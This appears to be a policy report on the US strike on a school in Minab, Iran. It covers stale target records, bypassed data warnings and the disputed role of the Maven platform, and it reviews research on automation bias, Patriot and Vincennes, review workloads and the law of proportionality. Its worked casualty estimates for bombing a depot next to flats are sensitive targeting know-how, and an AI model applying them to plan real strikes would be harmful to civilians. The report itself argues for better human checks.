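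Analysts could not update every record before the strikes began. According to CNN's account, as summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), they updated mobile and more threatening sites first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. Starting with mobile sites was sensible because a missile launcher can move within an hour, but keeping the unverified buildings on the target list for the first day was much less so.

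The Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed warnings that some records needed rechecking. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Central Command's civilian-harm team, which cuts had reduced from ten people to one, did not review the site.

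### The strike and the dead

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav counts at least six strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on the school. The Los Angeles Times reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school building and its grounds. The Associated Press (2026) more cautiously reports "at least one" US missile. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, so the type of missile is strong evidence of who fired it.

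Jeremy Scahill, whose outlet Drop Site News interviewed survivors, described one teacher's account in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The first explosion shattered the preschool's windows, and she told the children to get under their desks. After a second strike, she led her five- and six-year-olds outside and told them not to look back at the school, which was in flames.

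Counts of the dead differ:

| Who counts | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian authorities, in March | At least 175 | No separate figure |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| General prosecutor in Minab, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The state media total is the sum of 168 children and 14 teachers. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available, because it is the most detailed and an Iranian official had no obvious reason to understate the toll. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the breakdown as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a teacher. Amnesty International also counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The pupils on the prosecutor's list were 73 boys and 47 girls, although many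 reports call the school a girls' school.

### The inquiry and the UN finding

President Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence. According to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible. The head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered a fuller investigation and chose an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. The general submitted a report in April, which then stayed with Central Command for review.

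Cohen's sources criticised how the command handled the case. A damage assessment normally has three stages, and within a week the first two had indicated US responsibility. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that the later delay arose because the failures went back years. The DIA's own data were in question, so wanting investigators with no part in the strike is a fair reason to keep it out. But that does not explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

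In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike, and another US attack on the same day, amounted to war crimes. Reasonable grounds is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and a senior administration official said that "the United States does not target civilians". That statement denies a deliberate attack on civilians but does not address the mission's finding about verification. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that calling the strike a mistake would not settle whether the attackers had taken the precautions the law requires.

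The Pentagon has not released its report. In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials had for months described the investigation as nearly complete. A House bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but officials could still delay completing it. The causes of the strike were still not public on 22 November, according to a Russian-language summary of an article in The Atlantic.

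Several facts that matter to other headquarters therefore remain unknown outside the inquiry, including who last confirmed the entry, whether anyone asked for vetting, and which officers saw the warning about old data. The building's classification is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' sources say it was recorded as a naval facility, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the target list identified it as a factory.

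### The dispute over the role of AI

In March most accounts blamed people. Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign, said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. They thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since a program could have searched the internet or examined the images more closely. The New York Times reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models were to blame, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

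In September, officials involved in the inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven. Staff had entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected the platform to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why they expected this.

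Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract provides.

The March and September accounts are compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it, years before anyone put it into Maven. If the later account is right, some of the staff who might have caught the error then left the checking to software that Palantir says was not meant to do it. Palantir may be correct about its contract and still have sold a product that gave users the wrong impression. An outsider cannot judge that without seeing the training material and the screens the staff used.

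It is also unclear how much any program influenced the choice of this target. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. The Minab entry was already in the records, so a program could have recommended the site without discovering it, and a high rank would have made the old classification look as if it had been approved again.

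CNN reported that commanders bypassed warnings, which is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for a warning from Maven. The alerts may have appeared in the target-development platform without carrying over into Maven, or senior officers may have seen them while junior staff did not. A better connection between the systems would address the first problem, but the second is a matter of command discipline that a new alert would not fix.

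### Which check could have caught it

Several people had a chance to correct the Minab record or stop the attack:

| Check | Who owned it | What it could have found | What happened, according to reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic review of the entry | The DIA, as keeper of the database | The wall, the separate entrance and the playground | Several reviews, but no update |
| Passing on the 2019 remark | No known owner | A colleague's doubt about the site | The remark stayed in an unconnected tool |
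| Vetting of the intelligence | Central Command, which could ask for it | A school in public listings | Unclear whether anyone asked |
| Review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Central Command's reviewers | Differences between old and new images | Unclear whether anyone compared them |
| Warning about old data | The senior commanders who approved the strikes | A record overdue for rechecking | Commanders set it aside to save time |

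The periodic review was the best opportunity to catch the error, because it took place in peacetime, the evidence was visible from above, and a correction would have removed the building from every later list. Vetting was the best of the late checks, because it is the one meant to test whether the intelligence is true. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told reporters it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career and said he could barely find people for it in 2017, so the command may have lacked the analysts to do the work properly.

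The final approval could not substitute for keeping the database entry current. An officer who approves a strike on a naval facility sees the file's description and has little reason to question it unless something else in the file conflicts with it. An officer with hundreds of targets to approve in a day also has little time to search for a school in a foreign city. Rejecting the target would have changed only that day's list. The entry would have stayed in the database for other planners to use until someone with the authority to edit it did so. Human Rights Watch asks that militaries never base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations, but a strike like this one could comply with that rule because people approved the target, even though they relied on a wrong description.

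Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school* compares the Minab strike with the 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which also followed outdated target data.

### Controls on the record

Every target file should show, next to its newest image, the date of that image and the date when someone last confirmed what the building is for. Opening the file should not count as confirmation. The two dates can differ by years. If the accounts of the Minab imagery are right, showing both dates might have led a reviewer to ask whether the picture from 2019 or the classification from before 2016 was correct.

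Classifications also need expiry dates. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of fixed sites change their use each year. In a list of 1,000 sites, about 20 entries would be wrong after one year. After ten years without a check, about 183 would be wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent). Most of those sites would not have become schools, but nobody could tell which ones had without checking them.

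An expired entry should drop off the strike list automatically. If CNN's sources are right, the Pentagon already had warnings, and commanders in a hurry bypassed them. A commander may sometimes need to attack on old information, for instance when a missile battery is about to fire. The system could allow this for one target at a time and require the officer to enter a name and a reason. Letting an officer dismiss the warning for a whole list with a single click would defeat the purpose.

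Any remark about a site should appear in its target file, whichever tool the analyst used to write it. The basic encyclopedia number makes this feasible, because every tool could attach its notes to the same number. But a large compound needs more than one number. The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, assumes that the whole Minab complex had a single entry dating from when the school building belonged to the base. This is a guess, but it would explain how the building kept its military classification after it was fenced off. Analysts should split an entry when a wall divides a site, and check each part separately.

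Software could also compare each entry with public sources and flag conflicts. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want an automatic cross-check against services such as Google Maps. For Minab, such a check should have flagged a business listing for a primary school at the coordinates of a naval facility. A flag should suspend the target until an analyst has checked both sources and recorded which is right.

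Finally, each entry needs a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. At Minab the DIA kept the record, Central Command created the coordinates and Palantir supplied the platform, so each could assume that one of the others had checked. The owner would have to answer the entry's remarks, conflict flags and expiry notices. When the owner changes jobs, the database should require a new name. Giving one owner 5,000 entries would be no better than having no owner, so a command that cannot find enough analysts should shorten its target list.

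### What automatic checks will miss

A program can detect a new wall more easily than a change in how a building is used. If an army moves out of an office block and a clinic moves in, the roof may look the same for years. Public maps omit many schools, especially in poor or closed countries, so a missing listing is not evidence that a building is military. An enemy can also label a barracks as a school. The conflict flag would rightly stop the strike then, but only people with other sources could determine what the building was.

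False alarms are a further problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries describe places that have become civilian. A cross-check flags eight of them, but it also flags 56 correct entries, so only one flag in eight is right. An analyst who has just dismissed seven flags may dismiss the next one without opening the image, and nothing alerts the analyst to the two civilian sites the cross-check missed.

Since the strike, Palantir has built a function into Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and looks for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures for how many it missed. Some users had already expected, without good reason, that Maven would catch stale data. The new function gives them a better reason to expect this, which may make them less inclined to check for themselves.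 Central Command should therefore tell users in writing which sources the function searches, how old those sources may be, and how many planted errors it missed in testing.

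## Checking a machine's recommendation

A headquarters with fully up-to-date records can still attack the wrong place, because software can misread a recent photograph. Someone therefore reviews each target the software recommends before the commander approves it. The reviewer's approval adds information only if the reviewer might have rejected the target.

### What an independent check requires

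Suppose a program identifies a row of vehicles in a yard as army fuel trucks and nominates the yard as a target. A reviewer who checks this independently works out what the vehicles are from the images and reports, and only then compares the answer with the program's. Besides time and the freedom to refuse, the reviewer needs some evidence not chosen by the program. If one image shows a dairy's name painted on the side of a truck, but the screen displays only the three images in which the trucks look most military, the reviewer won't see the name, however long they study the screen.

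A reviewer's checks usually weaken gradually. On Monday, the reviewer opens every image and asks what it shows. By Thursday, the program has been right 200 times in a row and the queue is longer, so the reviewer reads the label first and then opens the image to see whether it fits. A cylinder on a chassis fits the label "fuel truck", but it could also be a milk tanker. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* calls the result "accept-and-forget thinking", in which leaders take a fast automated answer as correct and move on, assuming that the machine has already vetted it. A log that recorded only whether the reviewer opened the image would show no difference between Monday and Thursday.

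The habit of deferring to the program is hard to break because deferring is often reasonable. Suppose the program is right about 98 percent of nominations, the reviewer working alone is right about 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 nominations, they will disagree on about 116. The program is right in 98 of those cases (1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10) and the reviewer in 18 (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.90). A reviewer who overruled the program at every disagreement would be wrong in about 84 percent of those cases.

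But those 116 cases also contain 18 of the program's 20 errors. The staff can find most of these errors by re-examining each case, but they will find none if the reviewer defers to the program whenever the two disagree. An independent first judgement is therefore useful even when the reviewer is less accurate than the program, mainly because it shows which cases to re-examine.

### Four outcomes

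A reviewer can follow or reject a recommendation, and the recommendation can be right or wrong:

| | Reviewer follows it | Reviewer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | The staff benefit from the software | The staff lose a correct answer, possibly through algorithm aversion |
| Recommendation is wrong | The error goes forward, possibly through automation bias | The check has worked |

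Rejecting good advice can do as much harm as accepting bad advice. If a program recommends sparing a building because it is a clinic, an officer who dismisses the warning may kill the patients.

The table uses the word "possibly" because a single case cannot show a bias. Someone who follows a program that has been right 98 percent of the time will sometimes make an error by following it, even if they rely on it no more than its record warrants. Researchers need many decisions, and a known right answer for each, to detect a bias. Staffs in a war seldom have either, and they may never learn what was in a depot they decided to leave alone.

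People can also err by omission, failing to act because a machine gave no alert. Some staff reportedly made this mistake before the Minab strike, when they expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. In most experiments on military tasks, however, the machine gives advice and the person decides how to respond.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using a guide to its distinguishing features. Participants practised on five clear images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed ten harder rounds, with part of the aircraft hidden and only 10 or 7 seconds to decide.

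In each of these rounds, the participant answered first. In most, a recommendation then appeared, and the participant could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed about 20 percent of their answers. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence. They argue that people who know a little about AI think they understand it but do not yet recognise its limits.

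Their figures also suggest a simpler factor, which is that people who could recognise the aircraft had less need of advice. Participants who got every practice round wrong later changed more than 25 percent of their answers on an algorithm's advice, while those with a perfect practice score changed 18 percent.

### The West Point comparison

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They emailed 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

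| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed the answer after advice, in the summary statistics | 23% | 14% |
| Changed the answer after advice, in the comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
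| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain why they differ. The higher rates, 23 percent for civilians and 14 percent for cadets, cover all the rounds in which participants received advice. The lower rates are about half as high and come from the comparison of different kinds of adviser. They may count only some of the switches, such as those in the easier rounds, but this is a guess. In both sets, cadets changed their answers a little more than half as often as civilians.

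In the lower set, cadets switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they had described it as still in testing. For civilians, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take these results as evidence of well-founded trust, and it is sensible to pay more attention to a tested adviser. In the experiment, however, the description did not indicate how accurate the adviser was, because the researchers had randomised accuracy in the same way for both kinds. The cadets could not have known this. A staff officer who reads a supplier's claim about testing is in a similar position, so someone at the headquarters has to verify the claim.

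#### Following wrong advice

Switching is an error only when the advice is wrong. To count errors, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could confirm the answer from the picture. Civilians switched to a wrong recommendation in 143 of 1,592 rounds (the table's 9.0 percent), and cadets did so in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent). The advice was right in roughly half of those rounds, which made this error impossible. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, gives rates of 18.2 percent for civilians and 8.3 percent for cadets.

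Only two answers were possible, so wrong advice could change a participant's answer only when the first answer had been right. If the cadets' lead during practice carried over, they gave more right first answers and so had more chances to be misled. The rates therefore probably understate how much better the cadets resisted bad advice. However, the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

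#### Rejecting right advice

The figures for algorithm aversion, about 45 percent in both groups, should be read with more caution. Kahn and colleagues conclude that participants discounted correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. But if the advice was correct in about 796 of the civilians' 1,592 rounds, the 718 cases that the paper counts as aversion would mean civilians rejected correct advice 90 percent of the time. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already correct and who had no reason to change it when the adviser agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides useful evidence about following bad advice but little about how often people refuse good advice.

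#### Why the cadets did better

The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely more than they would have by guessing. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores in a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, and cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. That weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because five easy rounds are a rough measure of how well someone will do under time pressure.

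Military education is another possible cause. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the results as reassuring news about training. The paper is more cautious and says that it cannot definitively prove that training had an effect. It compares cadets with civilians and did not test any cadets before their training. The cadets did know more about AI than the civilians, but in the regression a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors. If lessons about AI had produced the difference, the regression would probably show some sign of it.

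The cadets and civilians also answered three years apart, and chatbots became common in the meantime. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because the average person still knows little about AI, but they accept that newer tools account for some of the cadets' greater familiarity. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

Even without these differences, cadets are not serving commanders. They had no troops waiting for their answer and no superior who would ask why they had delayed. Their adviser was also right only about half the time, far less often than any system an army would knowingly buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers who work every day with a good system may therefore be more likely to follow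 its rare mistakes than the cadets were to follow their adviser's frequent ones.

### Israeli soldiers and targeting advice

Other research on military personnel has found distrust of machines. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a decision support system that a military has used for targeting. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage (abstract quoted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

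In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study he helped conduct. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. He also complains that legal scholars often assume without evidence that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's advice.

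The complaint is fair, and given the finding, commanders should doubt that their reviewers will err in only one direction. But the finding doesn't show whether the participants judged well. Approval rates show which source people trusted, and a lower rate for the software is a mistake only if it deserved as much trust as the officers. Detailed information may have closed the gap because it let participants assess the evidence, as the abstract suggests, or because detail is persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding.

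Soldiers in an experiment also know that researchers are watching, and they do not have hundreds of other nominations to review. The disputed accounts of very short reviews in Gaza describe people under heavy pressure to produce targets. An officer who examines each case sceptically in an experiment might still approve almost everything near the end of a twelve-hour shift.

Users may also ignore a system altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reports on realistic simulations in which participants made decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people may give a decision aid's data no weight, contrary to what researchers usually assume. If so, a reviewer might agree with the machine only by coincidence, and a headquarters that examined only the approvals would mistake that agreement for trust.

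### Patriot and Vincennes

The American Patriot missile accidents of 2003 are one of two air defence cases commonly used as examples of opposite errors. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. One of the aircraft hit was a British Tornado. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its identification of friend or foe, an exchange of coded signals that is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones. An automated decision aid made an error, and the established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

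The Patriot crews followed bad output, but that does not prove that each operator had a personal bias. A crew trained to accept the automated setting is obeying its army when it does so. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) make the same point about procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and they assign responsibility for those procedures to senior levels of the organisation. They also discuss Army and Navy air defence incidents and recommend changes in training, design and procedures.

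The usual example of a crew rejecting a machine's correct output is the American cruiser Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral William Crowe, notes that the ship's Aegis combat system was never supposed to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that people had to do so. The official inquiry does not support Kahn and colleagues' account, in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this.

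A crew member identified the contact as an F-14 fighter after picking up a military identification signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the joint civilian and military airfield from which the airliner had taken off. The operator had to adjust the equipment's range by hand to follow a contact, and the range had been set to the airfield. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label.

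Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, and the crew's consoles would have displayed its rising altitude. Yet the sailor who relayed information about air contacts kept saying that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person under stress who expects an attack may reject information that does not fit. The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain without looking. The captain had less than a minute to decide, and the large screen he was watching could not display altitude in real time.

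The computer may also have contributed to the confusion by reassigning track numbers. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then the system had given the airliner a different number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending, so he received accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

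Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at that range and height could still have attacked the ship.

The Vincennes case is a poor example of people distrusting a machine's advice, because the system gave no advice about what the aircraft was, and the officer who passed on the false altitude had not looked at the true one. Crowe recommended studying whether to add a display that showed if an aircraft was climbing. Such a display would have addressed the problem more directly than telling the crew to trust computers more.

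### How many nominations a staff can check

A staff reviewing planned targets, unlike the crew of the Vincennes, can set its own pace. Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations in a day. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 250 person-hours, or about 21 reviewers working 12-hour shifts. If each reviewer spends three hours of the shift on meals, briefings and rest, the staff needs 28. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could finish all 1,000 in less than six hours.

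If 2 percent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, ten wrong nominations go forward. If the reviewers also mistakenly reject 5 percent of the 980 good nominations, or 49, they make 59 rejections in total, of which only ten are justified. A commander who sees those 59 rejections may conclude that the reviewers are too cautious and tell them to approve more, although they are still missing half of the errors.

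The length of a review alone does not show what share of errors it catches. A specialist may recognise a missile launcher in five seconds, and another reviewer may look at a misleading image for an hour without noticing the error. But a reviewer with 20 seconds cannot find a second source, read a report on the neighbourhood and ask a colleague, and will miss any error that only those checks would reveal.

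The opening of the war with Iran shows why such figures matter. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but this rate does not measure how long reviewers spent on each target. Planners had selected many of the targets long before the war, so a reviewer could have spent a day on one of them in peacetime. Several reviewers can also work at once, and commanders can approve targets in batches. Even if all the checking had taken place on the first day, 21 people could have spent a quarter of an hour on each of 1,000 targets, and Central Command is large enough to assign that many. The pace of the strikes alone therefore does not prove that the review was careless.

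The strike count isn't evidence of careful review either, since Minab was among the targets that day. The count also omits nominations that reviewers examined and dropped. If a staff attacks one nominated target in three, then 1,000 strikes require 3,000 reviews, which at 15 minutes each would occupy 63 people for a 12-hour shift. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know the number of nominations, the number of reviewers, how long each file was open and what the reviewers looked at.

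### Keeping the check independent

Four remedies address different weaknesses in a review:

| Remedy | Purpose | Cost for 1,000 nominations | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | To stop the label from guiding the reviewer | Longer reviews, and another look at every disagreement | People may cling to a poor first answer |
| Seeded errors | To measure how many errors reviewers catch | 12.5 person-hours for 50 planted cases at 15 minutes each | They cover only errors that somebody thought to plant |
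| A cap on volume | To protect the time for each review | No extra hours, but some targets wait | Commanders can lift it under pressure |
| A second reviewer | To give the staff another chance to notice an error | Another 250 person-hours | The second reviewer may copy the first or share the same bad source |

Everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered before seeing any advice. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much the order matters, but answering first is still a sensible precaution. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found the best designs make people verify a machine's output independently. A targeting screen could hide the program's label and score until the reviewer has written down what they think the object is and how certain they are. In the earlier example, the reviewer and the program disagreed 116 times, so another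 half-hour on each disagreement would take 58 person-hours. A different person should do that work, because the original reviewer has already committed to an answer.

Hiding the label achieves little if every file in the queue is a nomination, because the reviewer still knows the software proposed an attack. The staff can solve this by mixing in planted errors, such as a milk depot listed as a fuel depot, and genuine military sites that analysts have verified thoroughly. With both kinds, the staff can measure how often reviewers accept bad nominations and how often they reject good ones. If all the planted cases were wrong, reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

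A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent. If they catch 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent. The planted cases also have to resemble the software's real mistakes, because reviewers will catch obvious fakes and the staff will then overestimate the true rate. Above all, the system must make it technically impossible for a planted nomination to reach anyone who could attack the target.

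A daily cap on nominations should equal the number the staff can review, which is their total reviewing time divided by the time each review takes. Six reviewers who each spend nine hours a day reviewing, at 15 minutes per nomination, can check 216. If the software produces 1,000, the 784 least important should wait. The commander can raise the cap by adding trained reviewers. Shortening the reviews would also raise it, but would defeat its purpose.

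A cap could leave standing a missile battery that kills friendly troops the next morning. An exception for immediate threats deals with this, as long as the commander has to justify each use. Shereshevsky gives a further reason for restraint that applies even when every nomination is correct. The law permits armed forces to attack lawful targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past a shortage of targets limited the destruction. His argument is theoretical, and he admits that nobody knows whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software. A cap at least requires the commander to choose which targets are worth attacking.

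These checks also add work for people who may already have too much. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that requiring human control can increase the mental load on people under stress and lead to more accidents. The objection is serious in an emergency but weaker for planned strikes, where staff can reduce the load by reviewing fewer targets. If a headquarters cannot provide a second reviewer for every nomination, it should keep one for targets near civilians and for cases where the first reviewer was unsure.

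A second review adds more when it is independent of the first. If two people each independently catch half of the 20 errors, about five remain. But if ten of the errors come from an outdated record that both reviewers rely on, those ten will remain however carefully the reviewers work, and the second 250 person-hours will add very little. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source where one exists, and should not see the first reviewer's answer.

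On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the false report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion independently. Nearby, the captain of the frigate Sides had judged from his own radar that the aircraft was a civilian airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed Aegis gave the Vincennes a better picture than his. A second reviewer needs orders to report a disagreement even when the other person has better equipment.

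## Judging lawfulness and civilian harm before an attack

An attack on a building may be unlawful even if two reviewers have correctly agreed that it holds enemy ammunition. The commander also has to find out who lives nearby, look for a way to spare them, and decide whether the remaining harm is excessive. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Israel and the United States have not joined this treaty, but its basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

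### The commander's questions

Under the rule of distinction, the commander asks whether the law allows an attack on the target. Soldiers may attack combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives, which are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage at the time. The law protects other civilians and civilian objects, as well as soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

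The duty of precautions raises the question of whether the staff has done everything feasible to verify the target, and of which time, weapon and method would harm the fewest civilians. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which depends on the information, time and technical means available.

An attack is proportionate if the expected harm to civilians and their property would not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander can judge this only after deciding how to attack, because that decision determines how much harm to expect. A proportionate attack can still break the law if waiting two hours would have spared a family without reducing the military advantage.

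Courts judge the answers by what a reasonable commander would have concluded at the time. Trabucco and Larsen trace this standard to the trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic at Nuremberg. He had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The judges assessed his decision on the information he had and acquitted him on that charge, though they convicted him of other crimes. The Yugoslavia tribunal applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position would have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

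The standard therefore protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but not one who fails to review the available information. Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander must disregard a system that keeps producing errors, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. Someone therefore has to record the system's errors so that the commander knows how often it has been wrong.

### An ammunition store beside a block of flats

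Suppose an army believes its enemy keeps artillery shells in a warehouse at the edge of a town. Only soldiers work there, but a block of twelve flats stands 35 metres away. The commander wants to bomb the warehouse on Friday.

A program's finding that a building resembles other ammunition stores is weak evidence that it is one. Drone video of soldiers unloading crates of shells there on Tuesday is much stronger evidence, but a commander planning to attack on Friday still needs a reason to think the shells will be there. If a furniture dealer rents half of the building, it can remain a military objective, but the estimate of civilian harm should include the dealer's employees.

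Software is most useful for deciding how to attack. It can use the type of bomb, the angle of impact and the strength of the walls to calculate the blast. It can also use census data, phone signals and the time of day to estimate how many people will be at home. For example, it might estimate that 31 people will be in the flats at ten in the evening and nine at two in the afternoon, and that a large bomb would kill or seriously injure 30 percent of the people present, and a small one 5 percent.

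Such estimates often leave out secondary explosions. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the shells also explode, and that this would kill or seriously injure half the people in the flats.

| Attack | People in the flats | Expected casualties from the bomb alone | Expected casualties if the shells may explode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb, 10 p.m. | 31 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Small bomb, 10 p.m. | 31 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
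| Large bomb, 2 p.m. | 9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Small bomb, 2 p.m. | 9 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

For the small bomb in the afternoon, the last figure is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 4.5, or about 2.1. The small bomb at night looks safer than the large bomb in the afternoon if the staff leave out the shells, but twice as dangerous if they include them. Staff who saw only the first set of figures might choose a small bomb, drop it at night and believe they had taken every precaution.

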